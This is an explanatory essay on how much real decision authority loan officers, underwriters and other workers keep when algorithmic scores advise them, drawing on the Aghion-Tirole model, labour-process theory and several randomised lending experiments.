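# Human Discretion and Decision Authority Under Algorithmic Decision Support

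## Formal authority, real authority and discretion

Algorithmic decision support is software that gives a score or recommendation to a person, who then makes a decision. Loan officers, insurance claims reviewers and caseworkers in public agencies use such tools. Judges see risk scores, and software engineers approve code written by AI systems. Many of these workers may depart from the tool if they see reason to, which is usually called an override. Economists, sociologists and lawyers have each asked how much of the decision is left to the worker.

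A shopkeeper applies for 20,000 euros to open a second shop. The loan officer's screen shows his income, debts and repayment history, along with a score of 41 out of 100 and the word "decline". The bank's rules allow her to approve the loan anyway, but she enters "declined" and opens the next file.

Under the bank's rules, it was the officer who turned the shopkeeper down, but the bank's records don't show how she reached that decision. She may have read his accounts, called him about the lease and concluded that the second shop would fail. Or she may have had three minutes and signed knowing nothing about him beyond the score.

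### A model of who gets their way

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision regardless of who holds that right. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and the executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. The gap between formal and real authority arises from differences in information. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

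In the model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent advises her. They face at least three projects that look alike until somebody investigates, and some are harmful enough that neither person would pick one blindly. The principal puts in effort and learns every project's payoffs with probability *E*; otherwise she learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability *e*. When the principal has learned the payoffs, she picks her favourite project, whatever the agent proposes. When only the agent has learned them, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts, because she expects to benefit from it and has no better information. When neither has learned them, they do nothing.

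So the principal's choice prevails with probability *E*, and the agent's with probability (1−*E*)*e*. If *E* is 0.3 and *e* is 0.9, the principal has formal authority in all 100 of 100 cases, but her choice prevails in only 30. The agent's prevails in 63, and the other seven produce no project.

How hard she looks depends on what she stands to lose by not looking. Write *B* for her gain from her own favourite project and α, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of *B* that she can expect from his. α thus measures how far their interests agree. With *g*(*E*) for the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

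$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E)$$

and she keeps checking until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in:

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g'(E)$$

The left-hand side shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed or better aligned with her. Suppose the marginal cost of checking is *B* times *E*, which gives *E* = 1 − α*e*. If α and *e* are both 0.5, she learns the truth in 75% of cases, and the adviser's choice prevails in 12.5%. If both are 0.9, she learns the truth in 19% of cases, and the adviser's choice prevails in 73%. Her formal authority is the same in both cases, but she uses it less in the second because checking is less worthwhile, and within the model she is right to do so.

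Aghion and Tirole then added conditions that make a principal less likely to overrule an agent. A principal with too many agents to supervise learns less about each and endorses projects she would otherwise have refused. When a decision is urgent, she investigates only briefly, and if the agent's interests are close enough to hers, she does not investigate at all. In another variant, she can stop a running project at a cost *c*, but does so only if the gain from switching to a better one would exceed *c*.

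### A tool in the adviser's place

In the lending example, the loan officer is the principal and the scoring tool is the agent. *E* is the chance that she learns enough about the shopkeeper to form her own view. It depends partly on review time, the time she spends on one case before deciding. It also depends on pace, the rate at which files reach her and she must finish them, because pace limits the time available for each file. She may also have soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to record as data, such as her impression from an interview. The tool works from hard information, such as income and repayment history. The cost *c* is the burden an override places on her, such as a form, a supervisor's signature or a worse appraisal. Her discretion is the room she has to choose between outcomes within the rules. Scholars of public offices have long studied discretion of this kind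 under the name of street-level bureaucracy. It limits when she can act on her own view, because the bank forbids overrides above a certain loan size.

Substituting a scoring tool for the agent does not always work. An agent in the model who has learned nothing admits it and recommends doing nothing, but a tool can produce a score for every applicant, including one unlike anyone in its data. Its recommendation then prevails whenever the officer has no view of her own, with probability 1−*E* instead of (1−*E*)*e*. With the earlier figures, that is 70 cases in 100 instead of 63, and in the extra seven the officer follows a score based on no relevant information.

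Aghion and Tirole's agent works harder when the principal leaves him alone, because his work is then more likely to benefit him. For this reason, a firm in their model does best to overload its managers somewhat. A credit model, by contrast, does not become more accurate when the officer stops checking it, so the bank gains only the officer's time.

The largest difference is that the agent in the model has interests, such as perks, a career or a project that is easier to carry out, while a tool has none. *Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues) points out that algorithms have no purpose of their own, so somebody has to define their objectives, and the organisation also chooses whether to act on their recommendations. α then measures how far the officer agrees with the people who chose the prediction target, the data and the cut-off, who may be in a risk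 department or at an outside vendor. If they aimed only to reduce defaults and she also cares about keeping a good customer for twenty years, α is lower.

In the version of the model set out above, the boss holds formal authority. Aghion and Tirole also analyze the case in which the boss fully delegates that authority to a subordinate and can no longer overrule him. The loan officer is a subordinate with formal authority over the file, but her managers chose the tool, set her pace, write her appraisal and can abolish her right to override. They can lower *E* and raise *c* themselves.

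### Control through machinery, and choices about machinery

Sociologists of the labour process study how employers organise and control work, including who plans it and who carries it out. Harry Braverman argued in 1974 that modern management takes the planning of work away from the people who do it. The resulting loss of skill and judgement is called deskilling. In 1979, Richard Edwards divided an employer's control into direction (telling workers what to do, in what order and how fast), evaluation and discipline. He also described how control can be built into equipment. The assembly line set the pace of work, so a foreman didn't have to, and it kept workers at their stations.

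In *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) applied Edwards's scheme to algorithms. They argue that employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, to evaluate them by recording and rating, and to discipline them by replacing and rewarding. Decision support is a clear case of recommending, which they define as offering suggestions meant to prompt workers towards the decisions the designer prefers. One of their examples is close to Braverman's picture. A retail technology company that had long relied on the expertise of its fashion buyers mined the results of their past judgements and used them to recommend more profitable purchases to the buyers.

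The other mechanisms affect whether refusing the advice is worthwhile. Kellogg and colleagues retell a study of a telecommunications company whose salespeople received recommendations about which customers to approach. The salespeople could not see the basis for the recommendations, they lived on commission, and their own judgement often pointed to other customers. They pretended to comply and carried on as before. This led to a conflict with their employers, who ended up firing many of them. In the model's terms, the salespeople had a high *E* and believed in it, and later found out how large *c* was.

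This literature leans towards cases of conflict. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that its studies of bias lack counterfactuals, so nobody can yet tell when the algorithmic process is worse than the one it replaced.

A different tradition began in British coal mines. In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth published a study of how mechanised "longwall" mining had broken up the small, self-organising groups in which miners used to work. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London developed the idea further. *Socio-Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, explains that these researchers treated each production unit as a "socio-technical system" and studied its machinery and social arrangements together. They claimed that the same machine permits different ways of organising work, and supported this with a comparison.

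Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, compared two coal panels at neighbouring pits that worked the same seam with the same cutting technology and task roles. On the conventional panel, 38 face workers belonged to 14 groups, each with one main task and its own pay note. On the other, 41 men had formed a single team that shared one pay note equally and rotated tasks and shifts by its own scheme. The conventional groups spent 32% of their time at the face on work outside the production cycle, most of which one group had created for another, compared with under 1% for the single team. Absence was 20.0% of possible shifts on the conventional panel and 8.2% in the single team. Output reached 67% of the researchers' estimate of the face's potential on the conventional panel and 95% in the single team.

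Two panels are a small sample. The seams differed in thickness, so the researchers measured each face against its own potential. The conventional panel also had worse haulage, and the 67% figure is not adjusted for that. The men of the single team had set up their system themselves, and they may differ from men who would not have done so. Still, it is hard to attribute gaps this large to the cutting equipment, since both crews had the same kind.

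A bank with one scoring model has the same kind of choice. It can show loan officers the score before or after they form a view, and it can require a written reason for every override or for every tenth agreement. Jarrahi and colleagues use the word "sociotechnical" in this sense when they treat automatic acceptance of an algorithm's suggestions as a separate organisational choice. The sociotechnical and labour-process traditions disagree about what employers will do with the choice. The Tavistock researchers thought the self-regulating team fitted the mine better, and their output figures support this. Yet the conventional form was more widespread, which a labour-process theorist would attribute to management valuing control for its own sake.

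### Bias, aversion and blame

Psychologists study how well people use advice from machines. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiments behind both terms. In the experiments on aversion, people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperformed the human alternative. In those on automation bias, people missed a tool's errors even though they had access to information that would have exposed them. Other studies found that lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. Whether people favour or discount algorithmic advice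 evidently depends on the setting.

Officers who sign off on a tool's recommendation do so for different reasons. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed principal accepts a proposal because it is her best option. An officer with three minutes per case and a tool that is right nine times in ten also does well to sign. Automation bias requires that she ignored contrary evidence she could have used, such as a signed lease in a shopkeeper's file. The two can produce identical records but call for different remedies. Training might help an officer who overlooks the lease, while one who never had time to open the file needs a shorter queue.

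Organisations often answer worries about automation by promising a human in the loop, a person who must act before an automated process's output takes effect. Courts and regulators ask for more when they look for meaningful human involvement, the legal idea that a decision counts as automated unless a person has real influence on it. Having a person present does not guarantee that influence. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations, where they were most needed. Classifications of automation also tend to miss the difference between presence and influence. Wood's scale, which *Algorithmic Management* reproduces, has three levels: at the "conditional" level human managers step in when the system requests it, at the "high" level the system runs without needing them, and at the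 "full" level they cannot intervene. These levels describe formal authority. A rule requiring a loan officer's signature on every file would look safer than any of them, but the officer's *E* could still be close to zero.

One reason an organisation might keep the loan officer's signature is that somebody has to be responsible. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined high-profile accidents in complex automated systems, along with the press coverage of them. It coined the term in its title for a pattern in which responsibility for an action falls on a person who had limited control over the system. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. This may happen by accident or by intention. Although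 Elish studied accidents, the pattern carries over easily to lending. If a regulator later finds that the bank turned down sound applicants from one district, every one of those files bears an officer's name.

Aghion and Tirole noted that a growing number of legal specialists wanted liability to depend on real authority, so that a director who oversees few companies would be liable for more than one who oversees many. By the same reasoning, an officer who handles ten files a day should carry more of the blame for a bad decision than one who handles two hundred.

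### Measuring real authority

All of this assumes that an observer can tell who has real authority, and Aghion and Tirole called measuring it the key issue for testing the theory. One measure they suggested was how often superiors overrule their subordinates. The equivalent for decision support is the override rate, the share of recommendations that workers depart from. It is easy to collect because most systems log it, and it sets an upper limit on how many of a tool's errors workers correct. If a tool errs in 10% of cases and an officer overrides it in 1%, at least nine-tenths of its errors go through.

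The override rate is also hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole warned that agents censor themselves. An agent who knows his boss will reject a project does not propose it, so the count of overrulings leaves it out. Similarly, a loan officer who expects her supervisor to reverse her overrides may stop filing them, and the log will not show her disagreements. The rate can also be low because the bank's engineers built the tool from her department's past decisions, so it often recommends what she would have decided anyway.

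A better test is to vary the score while holding the file constant and see whether the decision changes. Lee and colleagues did something close to this at a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Showing officers worsened scores for some applicants would have been unethical, so they built two models of similar accuracy, one from a single earlier year of admissions data and one from two years. Each model scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of about two points where they differed. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw, and the officers did not know which model it came from.

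Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow as the gap between the scores widened. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, whichever model supplied it, but that pattern alone does not show that the score influenced the office's decisions. The engineers had trained both models on the office's earlier decisions, so the scores would be expected to track admissions even if the office ignored them.

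The experiment does not rule out a modest effect of the score. Lee and colleagues can exclude effects of more than about one percentage point in either direction, but the university admitted only 5.44% of applicants, so one point would be nearly a fifth of the average applicant's chance. The design also cannot separate officers who ignored the score from officers who used it but disregarded small differences. The conditions favoured independence: experienced staff read whole applications, the office presented the score as a rough guide to where they should direct attention, and no cut-off applied at any stage. These conditions differ from those of a system that displays the word "decline". The experiment does establish that experts can see a score and agree with it most of the time without the score driving their decisions.

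Changing the score can show that it influences an officer's decisions, but not whether it improves them, since an officer who gives sensible weight to a good tool will also respond to it. Judging that requires looking at the quality of the overrides. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. One officer overrides 50 decisions, all of them errors. Another overrides 50 at random and, on average, corrects five errors and introduces 45 new ones.

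| | Override rate | Tool errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who signs everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Officer who overrides 50 errors | 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Officer who overrides 50 at random | 5% | about 5 | about 45 | about 140 |

The two officers override at the same rate, so they are equally independent by the usual measure. But the first leaves 50 errors and the second about 140, and the second would have done less harm by accepting every recommendation.

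In a yes-or-no decision, an override helps only if the tool is more likely to be wrong than right about that case. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one in its favour before the loan officer opens the file. To justify an override, the evidence in the file must be more than nine times as likely if the tool is wrong as if it is right. For a tool that is right 99% of the time, it must be more than 99 times as likely. A careful officer with a good tool will therefore override rarely, and a bank that rewards her for a high override rate encourages her to make worse decisions. The threshold changes when one kind of mistake costs more than the other, as in lending, where a default can lose the bank far more than it would have earned in interest on a sound loan.

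However, this only works if somebody knows which decisions were wrong. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but not whether the shopkeeper it rejected would have. Lee and colleagues stress that college admissions may have no single correct answer to compare decisions with.

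## Lending experiments that varied the score or the lender's discretion

Lending suits experiments on decision support because lenders' accounts later show which loans went bad. In Colombia, a bank showed its credit committees a score for some applications and not for others. A credit-scoring company let half of its clients adjust the credit limits its model recommended. An American car lender sent half of its applications to people and half to an equation. All three experiments assigned applications or clients at random, so differences in the results are hard to attribute to differences between the borrowers.

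### Soft and hard information

If the owner of a small restaurant who once repaid a loan late asks her bank for another, the bank's records contain the dates. This is hard information, because anyone who looks up the dates will find the same ones. She has no audited accounts, so the loan officer estimates her sales by counting the tables she serves at lunchtime and multiplying by the average price of a meal. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) gives this example from BancaMia, a Colombian bank whose average loan to small businesses was below $1,300. Many economists consider such an estimate soft information because nobody else at the bank can check it, even though the officer can enter it into a form like any other figure.

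The economist Jeremy Stein argued in 2002 that technology that turns soft information into data can lead to larger, more centralised banks, because it replaces the loan officer's discretion. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, an earlier version of their study, pointed to the opposite effect. A single number that sums up an applicant makes a junior employee's work easier to monitor, so superiors can leave harder decisions to that employee.

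### Waiting for the score

At BancaMia, the loan officer takes each application to a committee that also includes the branch manager and one or two credit specialists. Officers screen applicants in the field, so the committee rarely refuses anyone. It mainly sets the amount and length of the loan, while headquarters fixes the interest rate. When the members cannot agree, they can send the officer back for more information or refer the case to a regional manager, who earns at least four times a loan officer's base wage and supervises between 15 and 80 offices. The members' bonuses depend on the loans the branch issues, regardless of who approved them, so referring a hard case to the regional manager does not reduce their pay.

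In 2010 a consulting firm built the bank a model that estimated each applicant's probability of default. The model used only information already in the application, including the officer's own ratings of things like the borrower's knowledge of the business, so the score contained no facts that the committee lacked.

Paravisini and Schoar ran a four-month experiment in eight urban branches. A research assistant sat in on the committee meetings and used a random number generator to assign each application to one of three groups as the committee began to discuss it. In the first group, the committee worked as usual, without a score. In the second, it saw the score at the start. In the third, it had to reach an interim decision first, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change its decision.

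Delaying the score helps separate two ways it can help a committee. It may provide useful information, if it weighs the details in the file better or faster than the members can. It may also discourage members from talking up a friend's application or passing an easy case to the regional manager, since they will look bad once the score is revealed. The score can reassure members too, because they can point to it if the loan later fails.

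If the score only supplied information, a sensible committee would wait for it, making careless interim decisions and often revising them. If it worked as a check on those decisions, members would do their thinking before seeing it. Any improvement in interim decisions over the usual process could not come from the score's content, because members had not yet seen it.

| | No score | Score shown first | Score shown after an interim decision |
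|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Average minutes per application | 4.7 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Share on which the committee reached a decision | 89% | 93% | 95% |

After adjusting for the size and type of application, Paravisini and Schoar estimated that a score added 0.76 minutes to the discussion, or about 16%. The extra time went to the applications that took longest anyway, which suggests that committee members were working harder rather than merely distracted by a new number. The share of applications left undecided fell by 4.6 percentage points, from 11%. Referrals to the regional manager fell by 2.3 points, from 4.8%, and the committees sent officers back for more information less often.

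At the interim stage, before anyone saw the score, committees that were waiting for one made a decision 3.9 points more often than committees that would never get one. By the end the difference was 5.2 points, so about three-quarters of the gain came from expecting the score alone. The 2013 version also reports that the waiting committees never reversed an interim rejection and only once referred a case upward after making an interim decision on it.

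The early gain may also have come from the interim decision being provisional, since people may commit more easily when they know they can back out. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the check because no group made a provisional decision without a score to follow. Committees hardly ever backed out, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out.

The difference between applications with and without a score also disappeared by the third month. Paravisini and Schoar think the members had learned to guess the score from the file. If so, the four-month averages understate the effect, which was about eight points in the first month.

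It is less clear that the decisions got better. Loans approved with a score were no larger or smaller, and their default rate was not detectably different. Because the committees seemed to have learned the score, Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight pilot branches with eight similar branches that had no scores. In the pilot weeks, the default rate was 1.2 percentage points lower, against a base of 9.5%, and the average return on lending was 1.5 points higher. The gain in profit is the least secure result, because both estimates are significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and rest on matching 16 branches rather than on randomly assigned applications. The evidence that returns varied less from loan to loan is somewhat better, and Paravisini and Schoar read this as a sign that credit was going to the borrowers who could best use it.

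The comparison of BancaMia's branches points to fewer defaults than the score would have predicted. If the bank's committees had catered to the score and ignored what they knew about the borrower, which is one worry about scores, defaults should have risen or at best matched the score's predictions.

### Did authority move down?

Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores decentralise decisions. The committees' formal authority did not change during the pilot, and loans above 8 million pesos went straight to the regional manager with or without a score. But the committees kept cases they would otherwise have handed over, and in that sense they gained real authority. These cases were not trivial, since without a score the applications that committees referred upward averaged $2,480, compared with $1,443 for those they settled themselves. Some of the larger applications may have been over the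 limit, however.

The shift was also small. The committees already settled 89 of every 100 applications, and with the score they settled about two more that would otherwise have gone to the regional manager. The loan officer's boss sat on the committee, and the experiment did not record whose view prevailed there. The loan officer might have had more say when the score supported his view, or less when it contradicted him.

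BancaMia's committees took on more decisions largely because their colleagues would soon be able to check them, so they did not gain independence in the usual sense. This may also explain why they worked longer once they had the score as a new source of advice, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model a person with a better-informed adviser checks less. The committees had previously been able to leave hard cases to the regional manager, and the score made doing so more embarrassing. This is one plausible mechanism, but Paravisini and Schoar say that they cannot identify the exact one, only that the score was not tied to pay.

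So the evidence supports a limited version of the claim: a score can lead the people closest to the borrower to settle more cases themselves, if the bank leaves them the right to decide. It cannot show that a bank will leave them that right. BancaMia's management said it wanted to decentralise loan approval, and it kept interest rates, bonuses and managers' workloads unchanged for the pilot. Once headquarters has a usable score for every applicant, it could raise the committees' limit or do without the committees. Stein's prediction concerns that longer run.

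### A slider for trade creditors

BancaMia's committees could disregard the score without asking anyone. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied lenders with less freedom. These were suppliers that offer trade credit, which lets other firms pay for goods later. They subscribed to Credit2B, which collects their payment records every month and combines them with financial statements, legal filings and other data. A neural network then scores each customer from 0 to 100, and Credit2B uses the score to calculate a recommended credit line. Most lenders had to include Credit2B's report in the loan paperwork. Some had to follow the recommended line exactly, while others could depart from it a little or with a senior manager's approval.

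The researchers worked with Credit2B to add an on-screen slider that ran from "conservative" to "aggressive", with the model's figure in the middle. When a lender moved it, the credit line in the report also changed, so the report matched the loan. In the previous section's model, the slider lowered *c*, the cost of an override, because the lender no longer had to explain a mismatch.

At the end of November 2018, Credit2B released the slider to a randomly chosen half of 428 lenders, which together had close to 500,000 borrowers. An email and a webinar encouraged the lenders who received the slider to use it when they had private information about a customer. The other half saw no change, and neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

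Credit2B's system did not save slider positions, so Costello and colleagues inferred the slider's use from the gap between the amount lent and the amount the model recommended. Before the slider was introduced, this gap averaged about 51% of the recommended line in both groups. It then widened by about 18 percentage points more for lenders with the slider, which Costello and colleagues describe as an "18% larger increase" in deviation. On a recommended line of $100,000, that is about $18,000 of additional widening. The estimate drops to 13 points in a stricter comparison of lenders dealing with the same borrower in the same month.

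Lenders without the slider therefore already departed somewhat from the model. The experiment compares more discretion with less, and Costello and colleagues warn against interpreting it as a direct comparison of people with a machine.

The lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. A lender might do this because it knew the model underrated those customers, or because it was too fond of them. The results on repayment help distinguish between these explanations.

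Over the following two months, lenders with the slider had, on average, a 13% larger reduction in late payment than the others, and they were less likely to send debts to a collection agency. Their customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

Nearly all of this gain came from private firms with no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. For listed companies, and for private firms that did have such an account, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. A listed company publishes accounts, and a firm with a Facebook page leaves information online that a model can use. Economists call a firm with neither opaque, and its suppliers may be the only outsiders who know much about it. Comments that some lenders had uploaded to Credit2B hint at what they knew. In one, a customer promised to pay eventually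 because the supplier had been decent enough to give it 45 days from the start, which is hard to record as a variable in a dataset.

Small private firms are the standard example of borrowers whose lenders rely on soft information, so it is surprising that the advantage disappeared for those with a social media account. Costello and colleagues suggest that models now gather information that once only a person in contact with the firm would have had. If so, some soft information becomes hard information as more of it is recorded. However, the experiment did not assign the accounts, and firms that have them may differ in other ways, such as age or line of business.

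Lenders with the slider also did worse with customers that had more than the median number of suppliers, where lenders were competing for business. These customers' payment got worse, and their Experian scores fell by 1.2 points relative to the control group. However, the increase in the same lenders' orders was 68% larger than the increase for control lenders. Costello and colleagues suggest that lenders accepted more risk in return for sales. Credit2B's model aimed only to predict late payment, whereas a supplier also cares about selling its goods.

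This is plausible, but the data do not establish it. The order figures are only totals for each lender, so they cannot show that the new orders came from the contested customers. They also rest partly on the borrowers' own projections. A 68% difference is hard to reconcile with unchanged lending totals, unless most of the orders were still to come.

Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, so they had not committed in advance to the groups of customers they compared. They chose the groups based on earlier theory about lending, and a machine-learning method that searched for the most affected customers picked out a similar set: private firms with little or no social media presence and at least four suppliers. That check supports the finding about where lenders departed most from the model, but it does not test where the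 departures improved results. Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

### An equation instead of an underwriter

In the car-loan experiment, the model handled its loans without human involvement, so no one could overrule it. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a lender that buys loans from car dealers. A dealer passes on a customer's application, several lenders bid for the loan, and the dealer chooses among the bids. An underwriter decides whether to bid and at what price.

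From 2013 the lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to a human underwriter or an automated system. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in a conference presentation of the study, reported about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to 140,000 loans. The automated system used a fairly simple equation whose weights came from a regression on default risk (Jansen, Shams and Nguyen, online appendix). The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into risk tiers by factors such as credit score and income, and everyone in the same tier got the same interest rate.

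The equation's loans earned about $2.70 more profit per $100 invested than human-underwritten loans, which earned $26.40. The paper reports this as a 10.2% difference. The equation's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a 6.8% reduction relative to the human rate. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher, on loans whose rate averaged about 19%. Riskier borrowers would normally be charged higher rates, so higher rates with fewer defaults suggest that the equation matched rates to risk better than the human underwriters did.

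About four in ten of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate their future payments. Among the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their original term, the profit gap was almost the same, at 2.5 points.

The two performed similarly on safe, simple loans, but the equation's lead in profit grew with risk and complexity. In the 2021 presentation, that lead was about 4.1 points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores and 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. It was also larger for borrowers with more debt relative to their income. Jansen and colleagues measured a loan's complexity by the likely error in forecasting default for that kind of loan, using more than 15 years of loans from before the experiment.

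Their main explanation is that people can weigh only so many things at once. A buyer might have a low credit score, heavy debts, an old bankruptcy and a nine-year-old car. Each of these changes how much the others matter, and a guideline that puts the buyer in the same tier as hundreds of different people ignores most of that detail. An equation can price each applicant separately. This helps less with safe borrowers, because almost any sensible price will do for them.

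The underwriters' pay also gave them a reason to set interest rates too low. Indarte (2021) notes in *Rise of the Machines*, a set of comments on the study, that they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. They earned the per-contract payment only if they won the auction, and a lower rate made winning more likely.

The effect appears just below a loan limit set by the lender. When a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value (more than $12,500 on a $10,000 car), the underwriter had to get an exception and charge a higher rate. Human underwriters funded a disproportionate number of loans just below this limit, where they could still make competitive offers. These borrowers were riskier than usual, and the underwriters priced their loans lower than the equation did. After three years, the default rate in this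 range was eight percentage points (38%) lower for the equation's loans than for the human underwriters' loans.

Indarte points out that the two explanations are difficult to separate, since complex loans may also be easier to manipulate. If so, the human underwriters' poor record on complex loans could be further evidence of bad incentives and little evidence about their ability. She suggests testing whether loans bunched below the 125% limit more often when they were complex. The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to keep the underwriters, because a lender whose staff are responding to $41 a contract can change how it pays them, but it can't do much about how many variables a person can hold in mind.

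She also observed that the researchers had no data on rejected applicants, which would have allowed a better check that the lender assigned applications at random. She asked whether algorithmic underwriting would do worse where soft information matters more, as it may in loans to small businesses. The experiment also leaves open how well such an equation performs when the past becomes a poor guide. Khoei, in *When Models Fail*, notes that car lenders differ widely in how much they automate, and tries to explain the differences by how automated underwriting performed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

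### What each experiment varied

The three experiments changed different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict on whether people or models make better loans. The trade creditors did better with more discretion, while the car lender did better with no discretion.

| | Comparison group | Treated group | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravisini and Schoar | A committee with the borrower's file | The same, with a score shown or on its way | Whether there was a score |
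| Costello and colleagues | A lender with the model's credit line | The same, with a slider to adjust it | How easily the lender could depart from the model |
| Jansen and colleagues | An underwriter with written guidelines | An equation | Who decided |

At BancaMia, people made the decision in every group, so the result concerns how a score affects the people deciding. It doesn't show whether the score alone would have decided better than the committee. Every trade creditor had a model, and the slider changed only how easy it was to disagree with it. The car underwriters did worse than the equation, but they never worked with it. An underwriter who could see the equation's price and change it might have done better than either the equation or the underwriters working without it, or might have changed the price to win more auctions.

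Human judgement helped most with opaque firms, while the equation's advantage was greatest on complex car loans. These findings appear to conflict because prediction is difficult in both cases, but they differ in how much the person knew beyond the model's data. A supplier deals with its customer directly and may hear about its plans or troubles long before they reach any database. A car underwriter is bidding on a stranger's application and mostly has the same hard information as the equation. A person with another source of information can help when a case is hard because data are missing, but a person looking at the same data adds little when the difficulty is that there are many data to combine.

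This inference comes from comparing two experiments that also differed in their markets, models and staff pay. Nobody has randomised soft information. The simplest test would be to let some underwriters call the borrower and give others only the file.

In both experiments, people used their discretion to compete for business. The trade creditors took on worse credit risk among the customers they had to compete for, and the car underwriters cut their rates on risky loans they wanted to win. For a supplier, this may be good for the firm as a whole, because a customer who pays late still buys its goods. For the car lender it was a loss, because the underwriters and their employer wanted different things. A lender that gives its staff more discretion will get more of whatever they are trying to achieve, so their pay matters as much as their knowledge.

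None of these experiments tracked individual overrides, and BancaMia's score was not even a recommendation that a committee could override. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people correct a tool's mistakes or spoil its right answers. Closer evidence comes from a Chinese lender that brought loan officers back to work alongside its model, and from an experiment on what people do when they disagree with a model.

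## Loan consultants at a German bank who cannot overrule the model

The American car lender's equation handled applications without any staff. A large German bank has automated its small private loans just as fully but kept its loan consultants. They sit with the customer, type in the answers and announce a decision that they cannot change. Two studies based on long series of interviews with these consultants describe what remains of their job.

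### One bank or two

For *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Strich, Mayer and Fiedler interviewed 39 loan consultants and 14 managers in 2019 at a bank they call Main Finance. They also spoke to 11 people at AI Provider, their name for the German IT company that supplies the bank's lending software. *‘Let Me Explain’* (2025), by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, draws on 70 interviews and informal conversations at a large German bank, 55 with consultants and 15 with customers, and on about 31 days of observation. The fieldwork ran from January 2019 to January 2025.

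The two studies almost certainly describe the same bank, although neither names it and Mayer and colleagues do not state that theirs is Main Finance. In both studies, the bank has about 135,000 employees and handed loan decisions to a learning system in 2017, and interviews began in January 2019. Anne-Sophie Mayer worked on both studies and collected the later banking data herself. The 39 consultants and the 55 therefore probably overlap, so the later interviews only weakly confirm the earlier ones. The later study does add the views of customers, whom the earlier study did not include.

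### What the consultants used to decide

Main Finance began working with AI Provider in 2001. Early on, its consultants had a decision support tool whose recommendations they could change or ignore. The version launched in 2017, which Strich and colleagues call CleverLoan, covers private loans of up to $100,000 and gives consultants no say in the decision.

| | Before | With CleverLoan |
|---|---|---|
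| Who assesses the applicant | The consultant, from documents and personal knowledge | The software, from the customer's details and outside databases |
| What the consultant may decide | Approval and terms | Nothing |
| What she enters | Paperwork for a loan she has already approved | The customer's details, in fixed fields |
| What comes back | A check of the paperwork by another department | An approval with terms, or a rejection, and a guide to explaining it |
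| Time until an approved customer has the money | Nearly four weeks | The same day |

Before the bank adopted the model, industry standards ruled out loans to unemployed or over-indebted customers, but in a borderline case a consultant could approve the loan at a higher interest rate. A former chief executive of AI Provider recalled that consultants defined themselves by their power to decide alone on a million euros.

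Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with a customer who wants $80,000 to renovate his house and has known his consultant for years. Under the old process, she notices that he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank, but she approves the loan because of their relationship. CleverLoan rejects him within minutes because his debts are too high. He offers to pay a higher rate, and she has to refuse. The example shows what the consultant lost, but her original approval is also the kind of inconsistent, subjective judgement that Main Finance blamed for its high default rates.

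Main Finance's other reasons were that online competitors approved loans in days and that the bank had too many service staff and too few qualified consultants. Strich and colleagues report that CleverLoan reduced defaults and raised profits, but they give no figures and had no comparison group. The case therefore cannot show whether the consultants' discretion had helped or hurt the bank's lending, unlike the car-loan experiment, which could show this for its underwriters.

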